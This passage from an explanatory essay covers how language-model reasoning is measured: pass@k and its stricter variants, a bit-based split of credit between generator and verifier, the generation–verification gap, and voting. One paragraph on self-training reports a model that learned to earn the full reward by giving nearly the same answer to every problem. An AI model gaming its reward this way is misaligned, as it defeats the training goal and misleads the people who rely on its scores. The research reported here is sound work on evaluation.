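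A simple precaution is to ask for an answer that is hard to guess. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) includes a task in which the model has to find how many activities can fit into a schedule. The answer is never above 16, and the base model's pass@k quickly approached 100%. When the researchers instead required the exact sequence of activities, the base model's pass@256 was about 14% and the RLVR-trained model's was about 64%, a large difference hidden by their tie on the first measure. But the stricter check doesn't always favour training. On a second task, finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, the trained models did poorly at producing the sequence itself, even compared with the base model.

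### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Stronger models also reach right answers through bad reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions by Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning rose with the difficulty of the problems and was substantially higher for pass@k than for best-of-N selection. Part of the apparent gap between what a model can produce and what a system can select therefore comes from answers that were right by accident.

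The annotators counted a solution as flawed if it jumped to the answer without showing the steps, even though the model might have had a sound way of getting there. They also counted solutions with arithmetic errors that cancel out as flawed, so the candy-hearts answer would probably fail.

CoT-Pass@K builds such a check into the measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts a sample as a success only if the answer is correct and so is the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. It then applies the usual pass@k estimator to the number of successes.

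On ordinary pass@K, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by RLVR, as K grew, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K up to 1,024. Its advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which has many physics problems and less uniform answers than the training data.

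One of the base model's answers shows what the new measure is meant to exclude. The problem asks for the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that its blue corners land where red ones were. The model correctly counted the colourings that work with no blue corners or one. For two, three and four blue corners, it counted 20, 40 and 46 instead of 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the final answer was right.

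Because the researchers drew so many samples, errors that cancel this neatly could have turned up by coincidence. The model could also have seen the answer in its pretraining data, and comparing it with a random guesser or a list of common answers wouldn't reveal that. The results on the 2025 AIME are therefore more convincing, since the contest took place after the base model's training cutoff.

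CoT-Pass@K has the weakness that somebody has to judge the reasoning, and there is too much of it for people to read. Wen and colleagues had a model with 8 billion parameters judge each solution three times, and reported results for requiring at least one, at least two or all three approvals. They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Requiring all three approvals would cut a 10% chance of accepting bad reasoning to 0.1% if the judge's errors were independent, but a model that misses an error once will often miss it again. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that the open models they tested, and even GPT-4o, were poor at spotting flawed solutions with right answers.

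A judge's mistakes matter more when K is large. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer 20 times by luck, and the judge approves bad reasoning 5% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 64% chance that the judge approves at least one of the 20, in which case the problem counts as solved. The judge may also undercount successes. It was instructed to look for missing steps, so it may fail a base model's short solutions for leaving out steps that the model could have supplied.

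The prompt can change the result too. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, studied Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that had already had some later training. It normally writes out its thinking before answering, but they trained it with a prompt format that leaves the thinking section empty. They chose 50 problems that the starting model had failed in 64 attempts with this format, then examined 192 further samples for each:

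| Model and prompt format | Right answer at least once | Right answer with sound reasoning at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, thinking section empty | 48% | 16% |
| After reinforcement learning, thinking section empty | 64% | 52% |
| Starting model, normal thinking | 60% | 50% |

Without any training, the starting model gets almost the same result as the trained one when it is allowed to think normally, although it also had a higher length limit in that test. Training appears to add a great deal of sound reasoning only when the first two rows are compared, as in the results of Wen and colleagues. With normal thinking before and after training, the difference on the last measure was between 2 and 10 points, which is within the margin of error for 50 problems. Lin and colleagues therefore think most of the apparent gain in coverage came from restoring a habit that the prompt had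 suppressed. They tested coverage in a single training run of one very small model, so their explanation may not apply to the results for Qwen2.5-32B.

### Requiring a minimum success rate

Another way to discount luck is to give no credit for problems that a model almost never solves. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of the model's answers are correct. With τ = 0.2, a problem counts if at least 20% of the model's answers to it are correct.

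Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). At k = 1, all thresholds have equal weight. At k = 256, about 92% of the weight is on thresholds below 1%. With a large k, Pass@k therefore depends almost entirely on whether a model ever succeeds rather than how often.

One of the test sets consists of probability problems with only 30 different answers among them. The starting model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions, solved every problem at least once when it had 8,192 attempts. On a harder set of the same kind, it beat the RLVR-trained models at large k and also on Cover@τ for thresholds below 0.01. By τ = 0.025, its score had dropped sharply. Averaged over five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the results were:

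| Model | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| Trained with GRPO | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| Trained with KL-Cov, which tries to keep answers varied | 33.6% | 23.3% |

The choice of threshold can change which training method looks best. On a set of integration problems, GRPO scored 66% and KL-Cov 62% at τ = 0.2, but at τ = 0.8 GRPO scored 49% and KL-Cov 56%.

Cover@τ doesn't check the reasoning, as *Beyond Pass@k* acknowledges, so a model that reliably reaches the right answer by a bad method gets full credit. A fixed threshold also ignores how easy each answer is to guess. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions passes τ = 0.2, while a 1% success rate on an AIME problem fails despite being ten times the rate expected by chance. A threshold set relative to each problem's guessing rate would be a better test for luck.

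A deeper problem with using Cover@τ to settle the dispute over latent ability is that a minimum success rate excludes rare successes by definition, whether or not they came from sound reasoning. Defenders of latent ability claim that some of these successes are real. Before training, the model would miss any reasonable threshold on the 20-step task, even though it can do every step. Cover@τ is a good measure of reliability, but low reliability doesn't imply guessing.

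### Measuring the division of work in bits

Even if a success involves no bad reasoning, both the generator and the selection step contributed to finding it. One way to estimate how much each contributed is to measure, in bits, how far each narrowed down the possibilities. One bit cuts the possibilities in half, so finding one number among 1,000 takes log2(1,000), or about 10 bits.

Let p0 be the chance that a blind guess is correct, and p the generator's success rate per attempt. Blind guessing needs 1/p0 attempts on average to find a correct answer. The generator cuts this to 1/p, and selection has to do the rest. In bits,

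log2(1/p0) = log2(p/p0) + log2(1/p).

The left side is the whole task. The first term on the right is the generator's contribution and the second is the contribution of selection. Some examples:

| Problem | Success rate per attempt | Generator | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 1 in 100 | 3.3 bits | 6.6 bits |
| Candy hearts, before training | 1 in 500 | 1.0 bit | 9.0 bits |
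| Candy hearts, after the idealised training | 67% | 9.4 bits | 0.6 bits |
| Program of 200 tokens | 1 in 1,000 | about 2,965 bits | 10.0 bits |

An AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so identifying the right one takes about 10 bits of information. A model that gets a problem right once in 100 attempts is ten times better than a random guesser, but selection still supplies two-thirds of those bits. At one success in 500, the generator supplies only a tenth of them. If training with the verifier then raises the success rate to 67%, the generator supplies about 8.4 bits that previously came from selection.

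If each token is picked at random from a vocabulary of 30,000, selection has to supply about 2,975 bits to find one particular 200-token program. If a model writes that program once in 1,000 attempts, selection has to supply only about 10 bits. The same would be true of a formal proof of that length. It makes little sense to attribute such a success to chance, even though the model fails 99.9% of the time.

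The selection term is the KL divergence between the system's distribution of answers and the generator's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, as the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Suppose that a system samples until the verifier accepts an answer, then returns it. If the generator alone is correct with probability p, every correct answer becomes 1/p times as probable as before, and every wrong answer becomes impossible. The divergence is therefore exactly log2(1/p). OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* states this result for any system that returns the first sample in a chosen set.

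In practice, a system usually uses best-of-n selection with a fixed n. Many papers gave the KL divergence between the selected output and the generator's ordinary output as

log n − (n − 1)/n,

using natural logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to a wider class of generators. For n = 1,000 it comes to 5.9 natural units, or 8.5 bits. Each further doubling of n adds about one bit, so getting 20 bits out of selection would take nearly three million samples. Selection alone could never find the 200-token program from random tokens.

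The true divergence can be far below the bound. In an example by Beirami and colleagues, a generator produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the scorer ranks 1 higher. Because the generator already produces 1 half the time, the divergence never exceeds one bit however many samples the system draws, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the scorer ranks all possible outputs and each is so improbable that n samples are unlikely to include the same one twice.

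A verifier that only accepts or rejects supplies at most log2(1/p) bits, and less if the samples sometimes contain no correct answer. With a success rate of 1 in 1,000 and 1,000 samples, about 37% of runs contain no correct answer, and the verifier contributes 5.4 bits on average. The 10 bits in the table assume a system that keeps sampling until it succeeds.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

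The split depends heavily on the baseline. Random tokens are a very weak baseline because almost all random sequences are gibberish, so most of the 2,965 bits credited to the generator are for writing valid code at all. Suppose the baseline is instead a program writer who knows the language but hasn't seen the task, and who writes a correct program by chance once in a million attempts. With the model and verifier unchanged, the whole task is then about 20 bits, and a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts supplies half of them.

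A stronger baseline can make the generator's contribution negative. If the correct answer to a MATH problem is 2, and 3% of training problems have that answer, a guesser who draws answers in proportion to their frequency is right 3% of the time. Against this baseline, a model that is right 1% of the time contributes −1.6 bits, because its samples are right less often than guesses made without reading the problem. Yona and colleagues found a version of this for the Pythia models.

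p0 is also hard to work out for programs and proofs, because many different texts can be correct. For example, renaming a variable doesn't stop a program from working. If a program has ten names that the writer can choose freely from 1,000 options each, about 2^100 versions of it work equally well, and the difficulty of guessing one of them falls by 100 bits. Different methods of solving the problem reduce the difficulty further. The figure of 2,975 bits is for one exact text, so it overstates the difficulty of finding any correct one.

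Uncertainty about p matters most when the answer is a short number. One success in 500 attempts left a range of possible success rates from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90, so with a baseline of 1 in 1,000 the generator's contribution could be anywhere from −4.3 to 3.5 bits. The data don't establish whether the model helped, and dividing the credit meaningfully between the generator and selection would take more samples. For the long program, the same uncertainty changes the generator's contribution by only a few bits out of thousands.

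Bits also don't measure credit, because they count how much each part narrows the possibilities, regardless of how difficult or important the narrowing is. Suppose that 1,000 candidate programs are all well written and differ only in the central idea, which is right in one of them. Selection supplies only about 10 bits, but those bits include the choice that makes the program work, and a programmer might reasonably say that the model never knew how to solve the problem. If instead all 1,000 programs had the right idea and all but one failed because of small copying errors, selection would still supply about 10 bits, but the model would deserve most of the credit.

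The source of the selection bits also matters. An answer key for the AIME contains the answer, so a system that has one could return 73 for the candy-hearts problem without using a model. A proof checker such as Lean can reject 999 bad proofs and accept the good one without containing a proof of the theorem. Both would supply 10 bits when the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, but only the answer key requires somebody to have already solved the problem.

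## The gap between producing an answer and recognising one

Answer keys and proof checkers are separate from the model whose answers they check. But the model can also check its own answers if someone shows them to it and asks which are right. The case for crediting a success to the model is stronger when the model can pick out its own rare correct answer than when it needs an answer key to find it.

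Checking an answer can take far less work than finding one. Graph colouring means giving each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two linked points share a colour. For a network with 15 points and 24 links, there are about 14 million ways to assign three colours, but checking a proposed colouring takes only 24 comparisons. Filling in a Sudoku grid may also take a long search, but checking it only means looking for repeats in each row, column and box. Both belong to a class of problems called NP, whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no method can solve all of these problems quickly as they get larger.

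### Why easy checking doesn't make a model a good checker

The contrast between finding and checking concerns how the work grows with problem size under the best possible methods, and doesn't describe how a language model handles a particular problem. An ordinary program can colour 15 points in a fraction of a second, while a language model may be bad at both finding a colouring and checking one.

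Checking also has to be accurate at every step. Suppose a model compares each pair of linked points correctly 95% of the time and otherwise reports a clash that isn't there. One false alarm is enough to reject a colouring, so with 24 links the model would accept a correct colouring only 29% of the time.

Familiarity with the task also affects how well a model recognises a correct answer. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue that a task's complexity should make little difference to a model that works by approximate retrieval. They tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on Blocksworld, a puzzle that involves planning a series of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks, and on a disguised version of it. GPT-4 rejected 15% of correct plans in the ordinary version and 97% in the disguised one. Checking a plan takes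 the same logic in both, so the difference must come from the model.

For some questions, checking an answer is no easier than producing one. Someone who doesn't know what year a treaty was signed can't check a proposed year by reasoning about it.

### How to measure the gap

The generation–verification gap is the improvement in accuracy that a verifier brings by filtering or reweighting a generator's answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it for any generator f and verifier g. Let J(f) be the generator's average accuracy. The verifier scores each answer y to a problem x, and a weight function w turns the score into a weight. The reweighted generator f′ gives each answer a probability proportional to

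f(y | x) × w(score of y).

The gap is then

gap(f, g) = J(f′) − J(f).

If one model plays both roles, this becomes gap(f, f), which measures how much a model can improve its answers by judging them itself.

In their experiments, one round worked as follows:

1. The generator answered each problem 128 times.
2. The verifier read the problem and each answer, and scored the answer once. In one version it wrote out its reasoning and then gave a mark from 1 to 10.
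3. Answers below a threshold got a weight of 0 and the rest got a weight of 1.
4. The researchers subtracted the accuracy of all the answers from the accuracy of those that remained.

Suppose that 32 of the 128 answers are correct, and that the verifier keeps 24 of these and 24 of the 96 wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 25% among all the answers to 50% among those kept, so the gap is 25 percentage points. The verifier kept right answers at three times the rate of wrong ones, which tripled the odds of a kept answer being correct from 1:3 to 1:1. A yes-or-no verifier helps only if it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, and if the rates are equal, the gap is zero.

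A model that is already 98% accurate can gain at most two points, and its remaining mistakes may be hard to spot. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the largest improvement possible:

relative gap = average of (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before).

In the example it is 25/75, or one third. A rise from 98% to 99% would give a relative gap of one half.

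### Results by model size and task

Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on school word problems and competition mathematics. The smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers, even though they solved some of the problems. Larger models gained a little. On the word problems, filtering by its own yes-or-no verdicts added 3 points to the 70% accuracy of Qwen-1.5 with 32 billion parameters. When the models scored answers from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute, but the absolute gap showed no such trend.

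When one model generated answers and a different model verified them, a stronger verifier increased the gap and a stronger generator reduced it, presumably because the stronger generator's errors were harder to detect.

The task made a large difference. The table shows results for Qwen-2 models on factual questions and on Sudoku with a four-by-four grid:

| Model size | Facts: accuracy | Facts: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
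|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

The largest model almost tripled its Sudoku accuracy, to about 26%, by judging its own grids. The smaller models gained nothing, although checking a four-by-four grid is easy for a person. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' pretraining data included examples of people checking mathematics but not Sudoku grids.

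### What the gap means for credit

When a model filters its own answers, somebody still has to write the prompts and run the loop, but the loop contains no information about the correct answer. The model separates right answers from wrong ones using only the problem and its own weights, so the verifier is in effect inside the model. This makes the case for crediting the model much stronger, although it may still need many attempts. If only an outside verifier can tell the answers apart, the model proposed the correct answer but the ability to recognise it belongs to the verifier.

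A verifier has to be very accurate to pick out a rare correct answer. At the candy-hearts problem's illustrative rate of one in 500, a verifier that triples the odds raises the chance of returning 73 from 0.2% to 0.6%. In the earlier accounting, it supplies 1.6 of the 9 bits required for selection. For a kept answer to be as likely right as wrong, the verifier would have to be about 500 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. A positive average gap is therefore weak evidence that a model could find its own one-in-500 successes, especially since most of the average comes from problems that the model solves fairly often.

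A gap of zero is also weak evidence that the model can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones, because the result depends on how researchers ask it to judge them. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 with 14 billion parameters label its answers "Correct" or "Incorrect", then kept the 20% with the highest probability of "Correct". Accuracy fell by 5.6 points. When the same model reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, filtering raised accuracy by 1.8 points. The ability to check answers, like the ability to solve problems, can be latent, and a bad prompt may fail to elicit it.

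### From GPT-4 to reasoning models

In the best-known negative result, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023, *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*) gave GPT-4 100 small graphs to colour, and it got 16 right at the first attempt. They then had it check each colouring, describe any errors and try again, for up to 15 rounds. Only one final answer was correct. In 40 runs, GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point but failed to recognise it, and in 39 of these it reported clashes that did not exist.

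When a simple program checked its answers, GPT-4 solved about 40 of the graphs. Its score changed little whether the program listed every error or only asked for another try. GPT-4 also solved 40 when it produced fifteen independent samples and the program picked out any correct one. The feedback seems to have helped only by giving GPT-4 more attempts and reliably stopping it once an answer was correct.

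In a separate test, GPT-4 judged 500 colourings, of which 118 were correct. It accepted 5 of the correct ones (4%) and 25 of the 382 incorrect ones (7%). The difference is small enough to be chance, but the result is no evidence that GPT-4 can tell correct colourings from incorrect ones. If GPT-4 had filtered its own colourings at these rates, about 11% of those it kept would have been correct, compared with 16% before filtering.

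The 2024 study extended the comparison to other tasks, including the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24:

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks and retries | 15 samples, a program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 68% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 9% |

On three of the four tasks, the whole system should get most of the credit for the higher scores in the last column. Blocksworld is the exception, because GPT-4 gained 15 points there by checking itself, more than half of what it gained from 15 samples and a perfect checker. So even in 2024, the evidence didn't support a general claim that language models can't recognise their own correct answers.

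Later reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, make the comparison harder to interpret. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine kinds of task. Its measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of the answers the verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all answers, which is the same as Song and colleagues' gap for a yes-or-no verifier. The strongest reasoning models gained the least from judging their own answers. Song and colleagues tested older base models, so this result does not necessarily conflict with their finding that the relative gap grows with scale.

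Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check adds little. They searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If this explanation is right, a gap near zero can mean either that a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or that it has already used that ability before answering. In the second case, the single-attempt score already reflects the ability, and the model deserves credit for it.

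But a phrase such as "let me check" doesn't prove that the model actually checked anything. Lu and colleagues also found that the gains were small partly because models tended to accept wrong answers that resembled their own. The training that turned base models into reasoning models made them accept more of their own wrong answers, but it also made them better at judging answers from other model families. They had learned more about what a correct solution looks like, though they were still likely to miss the kinds of errors they made themselves.

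Newer models still make mistakes in graph colouring. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) tested models including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on the task and traced their errors to made-up features of the problem. GPT-4's imaginary clashes were errors of the same general kind. But the newer models were solving problems rather than checking solutions, so the study doesn't establish how well they would recognise a correct colouring.

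### Training on a model's own judgements

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's own verdicts can replace the answer key in training. They sampled 32 answers to each problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and rewarded those that agreed with the most common one. With two sets of training problems, the model's best accuracy on other problems was about double its starting accuracy and matched that of a model trained with reference answers. The model improved without any outside information about the correct answers, which supports the view that such training mostly brings out what a model already has.

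On a third, harder set, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, because the model had learned to earn the full reward by giving nearly the same final answer to every problem. Training with the reference answers prevented this and continued to help. Rewarding agreement would also make rare correct answers even rarer, because they almost never win a vote.

Song and colleagues found a similar limit when they repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen-1.5 models on answers that the models themselves had generated and accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Pass@k rose at small k but fell at large k, and the researchers think the fall may have happened because the models failed to recognise rare correct answers. For the 7B model, pass@k at large k did not fall when they filtered with reference answers, but it did when they used a larger, imperfect model as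 the verifier, so in this experiment the ability to preserve rare correct answers came from the answer key.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded some Qwen2.5 models for solving mathematics problems and others only for correctly judging whether their own solutions were right. Averaged over six benchmarks, the models trained to judge solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained to judge scored 38.4% and the model trained to solve scored 38.9%, and the model trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens.

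The reverse effect, from solving to judging, was unreliable. Training in solving problems changed the models' accuracy at judging another model's solutions by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points for the three model sizes, while training in judging improved it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. The two methods were nearly equal at the largest size, so the claim that learning to solve doesn't help with judging is better supported for the smaller models.

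These results suggest that solving and checking overlap. One way to judge an answer is to solve the problem again and compare, so practice at judging may also be practice at solving. An answer key supplied the labels, so the results don't show that models can learn to check without outside help.

### Combining weak verifiers

A model that can't reliably recognise its own correct answers may still do well with help from other models. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a system that combines the verdicts of 33 imperfect verifiers. Some are reward models, which score answers, and others are language models prompted to act as judges.

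The main difficulty is deciding how much to trust each one without knowing the correct answers. Weaver turns each score into a yes or no, discards the least useful verifiers and estimates the quality of the rest from how often they agree. Suppose that half of all answers are correct, and that two verifiers each accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Each then accepts 60% of all answers. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept the same answer 36% of the time, but in fact they do so 40% of the time. In general,

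extra agreement = p(1 − p) × d1 × d2,

where p is the share of answers that are correct, and d1 and d2 are the differences between each verifier's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. With three or more verifiers, there are enough pairs to estimate each difference. Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimate p from a small labelled sample, about 1% of the test set.

Weaver then combines the verdicts using Bayes' rule. A yes from either verifier in the example doubles the odds that an answer is correct, so yeses from five such verifiers would multiply the odds by 32. This assumes that the verifiers make their mistakes independently. If they all accept the same plausible error, five yeses may provide little more evidence than one.

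Saad-Falcon and colleagues generated 100 responses per question with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and compared ways of choosing one. These are averages over four benchmarks:

| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take the first response | 68.4% |
| Self-verification | 66.9% |
| Simple average of ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Oracle verifier | 91.9% |

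The Weaver paper defines the "generation–verification gap" as coverage minus the accuracy of the returned answers, so a smaller gap is better. The gap is 25 points for self-verification and 4.2 for Weaver. Both use the same kind of samples from the same generator, and self-verification did slightly worse than taking the first response. Almost all of the ability to pick out correct answers therefore came from the other models, and the 87.7% should be credited to the whole system rather than to Llama.

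Some of Weaver's verifiers may also have been solving the questions themselves. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, so repeated guessing would soon produce every option. A verifier that knows the answer can then select it, even if the generator produced it only once. On harder problems from a mathematics competition, Weaver had trouble selecting a correct answer because so few of the candidates were correct. Such cases matter most for latent ability, and in them a large group of verifiers was still a poor substitute for an answer key.

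Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a single verifier with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. So a model far smaller than the generator can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, at least for questions like those it was trained on.

### Facts that a model can recognise but not recall

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found large gaps on factual questions, where Song and colleagues had found gaps near zero. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. All the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a time, a model could judge statements about a cure much better than chance but could almost never name the cure when asked.

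This is good evidence of latent knowledge because it doesn't depend on getting a correct answer by chance among hundreds of samples. The fact had changed the model's weights enough to affect its judgements but not enough to determine its answers.

Song and colleagues asked models to judge their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Judging supplied answers is an easier test, because the error that leads a model to produce a wrong answer will often lead it to accept that answer too. Supplying the correct answer also narrows the possibilities for the model, which is part of solving the problem.

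Results for GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI, show that the size of the gap depends on whether scores are adjusted for guessing. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, the model was right 50% of the time. When checking proposed scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, an average of 84%. Random guessing would get 50% on the yes-or-no questions and almost nothing on the open ones. Measured from chance, the model got 68% of the possible improvement in checking and about 50% in recall, so the gap is about half as large as the raw figures suggest. More reasoning effort did not close it, which fits the idea that reasoning can't replace a missing fact.

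Recognising a correct answer also requires rejecting wrong ones. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to one of their invented facts and trained the models on the new version, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers. Such a model would confirm the correct answer whenever someone proposed it, but its verdicts couldn't be used to choose between the two. Evidence that a model accepts its correct answers is therefore weak without its acceptance rate for wrong ones.

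### Models that check mathematical proofs

Proofs written in ordinary mathematical language are a harder test, because they have no final number to compare and a program such as Lean can't read them directly. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can reduce the number of bad proofs that human experts have to read. It allows the verifier to reject at most a small share of valid proofs, such as 5%, because valid proofs of hard results are rare, and measures how many invalid proofs the verifier can reject within that limit.

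The OSVerify method separates finding possible errors from judging them. It first splits a proof into parts, and a model looks for errors in the whole proof and in each part. OSVerify then checks each suspected error separately to decide whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. It repeats this judgement several times and rejects the proof if enough verdicts confirm any one error.

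With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, they compared this with asking the same model 16 times whether the whole proof was valid. The table gives the share of invalid proofs rejected when the verifier could reject no more than 5% of valid ones:

| Test set | Repeated whole-proof judgements | OSVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69.2% | 84.7% |
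| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% |

The valid proofs in Putnam100 are official solutions and the invalid ones come from AI models, so a verifier might tell them apart partly by style. Hard2Verify avoids this problem because models wrote all of its proofs. The researchers also chose the rejection thresholds using the test sets, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic for new proofs.

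The model's weights were the same in both columns, so the improvement came from how the researchers used it. Simply asking for a verdict had greatly understated the model's ability to tell correct proofs from flawed ones. Part of the credit goes to the procedure, which splits up the proof and combines the verdicts, but the procedure contains no mathematics, and the model made all the judgements about what was wrong.

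With stronger models, OSVerify found errors in each of 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, and human experts confirmed them. The main results still held after the errors were corrected. Nie and colleagues also paired OSVerify with an AI system that writes proofs, and the two systems together proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a field that links number theory and geometry. OSVerify accepted the final proofs, and experts later confirmed them.

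No answer key existed for these statements, and the system used no formal proof checker. The experts checked the proofs only after the search was over, so their judgement can't have guided it. The credit for finding the proofs therefore belongs to the AI system, including its verifier. How much of that credit belongs to the model that wrote the proofs depends on whether it could have rejected its own failed attempts, which the experiment did not test separately.

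## Returning one answer when no verifier is available

In ordinary use, a system has to return one answer, usually without an answer key to help it choose. A common objection to large-sample success rates is therefore that they assume somebody can tell which sample is right. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to self-correction, where a model reviews its answer and tries again. If the correct answers are already known, they write, "there seems to be little reason to deploy LLMs for problem-solving".

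Earlier studies of self-correction had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop, so it never had a chance to spoil a right answer. Huang and colleagues repeated this with GPT-3.5 and then took the key away:

| GPT-3.5 | School word problems (GSM8K) | Multiple-choice common sense |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| Up to two revisions, stopping when the key says the answer is right | 84.3% | 89.7% |
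| Two revisions without the key | 74.7% | 41.8% |

On the multiple-choice questions, self-correction gained 14 percentage points with the answer key and lost 34 without it. A user wouldn't have the key, so the test with it showed a gain where the user would see a large loss.

### When the most common answer is wrong

The usual way to choose an answer without a verifier is majority voting, also called self-consistency. The system returns the most common final answer, even if fewer than half of the samples gave it. This often works well. In another test, Huang and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 88.2% by voting over nine answers.

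Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose that a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and that its other answers hardly ever repeat:

| Samples | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 57% | about 8% |
| 32 | 97% | about 0.5% |

Among 32 samples, the right answer comes up about three times and the common wrong answer about 13 times. Pass@32 is 97%, but a user who takes the most common answer is less likely to get the right answer than one who takes a single sample.

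Voting can find the right answer even when that answer has a low probability, as long as it is more likely than any single wrong answer. If the right answer still had a probability of 10% but no wrong answer had more than 2%, the vote would almost always be right with enough samples. The right answer to the candy-hearts problem, at a rate of one in 500, could win in the long run only if every wrong answer were even rarer. The model would then need at least 500 different wrong answers and would look much like a random guesser.

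### Ten thousand samples per problem

Brown and colleagues provide the large-scale evidence for this gap. They drew 10,000 independent samples per problem from two Llama-3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on school mathematics, competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. For a fifth task, they gave another model up to 250 attempts to fix each real software bug from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark.

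Coverage rose with the number of samples on all five tasks. On the software bugs it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Gemma-2B, a small model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on the competitive programming problems. Many of the curves roughly followed the formula

log(coverage) ≈ a·k^b,

where k is the number of samples and a and b are constants fitted to each curve. Coverage often rose by similar amounts each time k was multiplied by ten. More samples did not always help, though. The Pythia models solved none of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts each.

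For the two mathematics tasks, Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of choosing an answer without the answer key: majority voting, picking the answer that a reward model scored highest, and a vote in which each sample was weighted by its reward-model score.

All three selection methods improved at first and then levelled off. The paper's abstract puts the plateau at several hundred samples, while its detailed results put it at around 100. For the 8B model on competition mathematics, increasing the samples from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most raised its accuracy from 40.50% to 41.41%. On the 128 test problems, the extra 9,900 samples per problem therefore added about 20 problems to coverage and about one to the number answered correctly.

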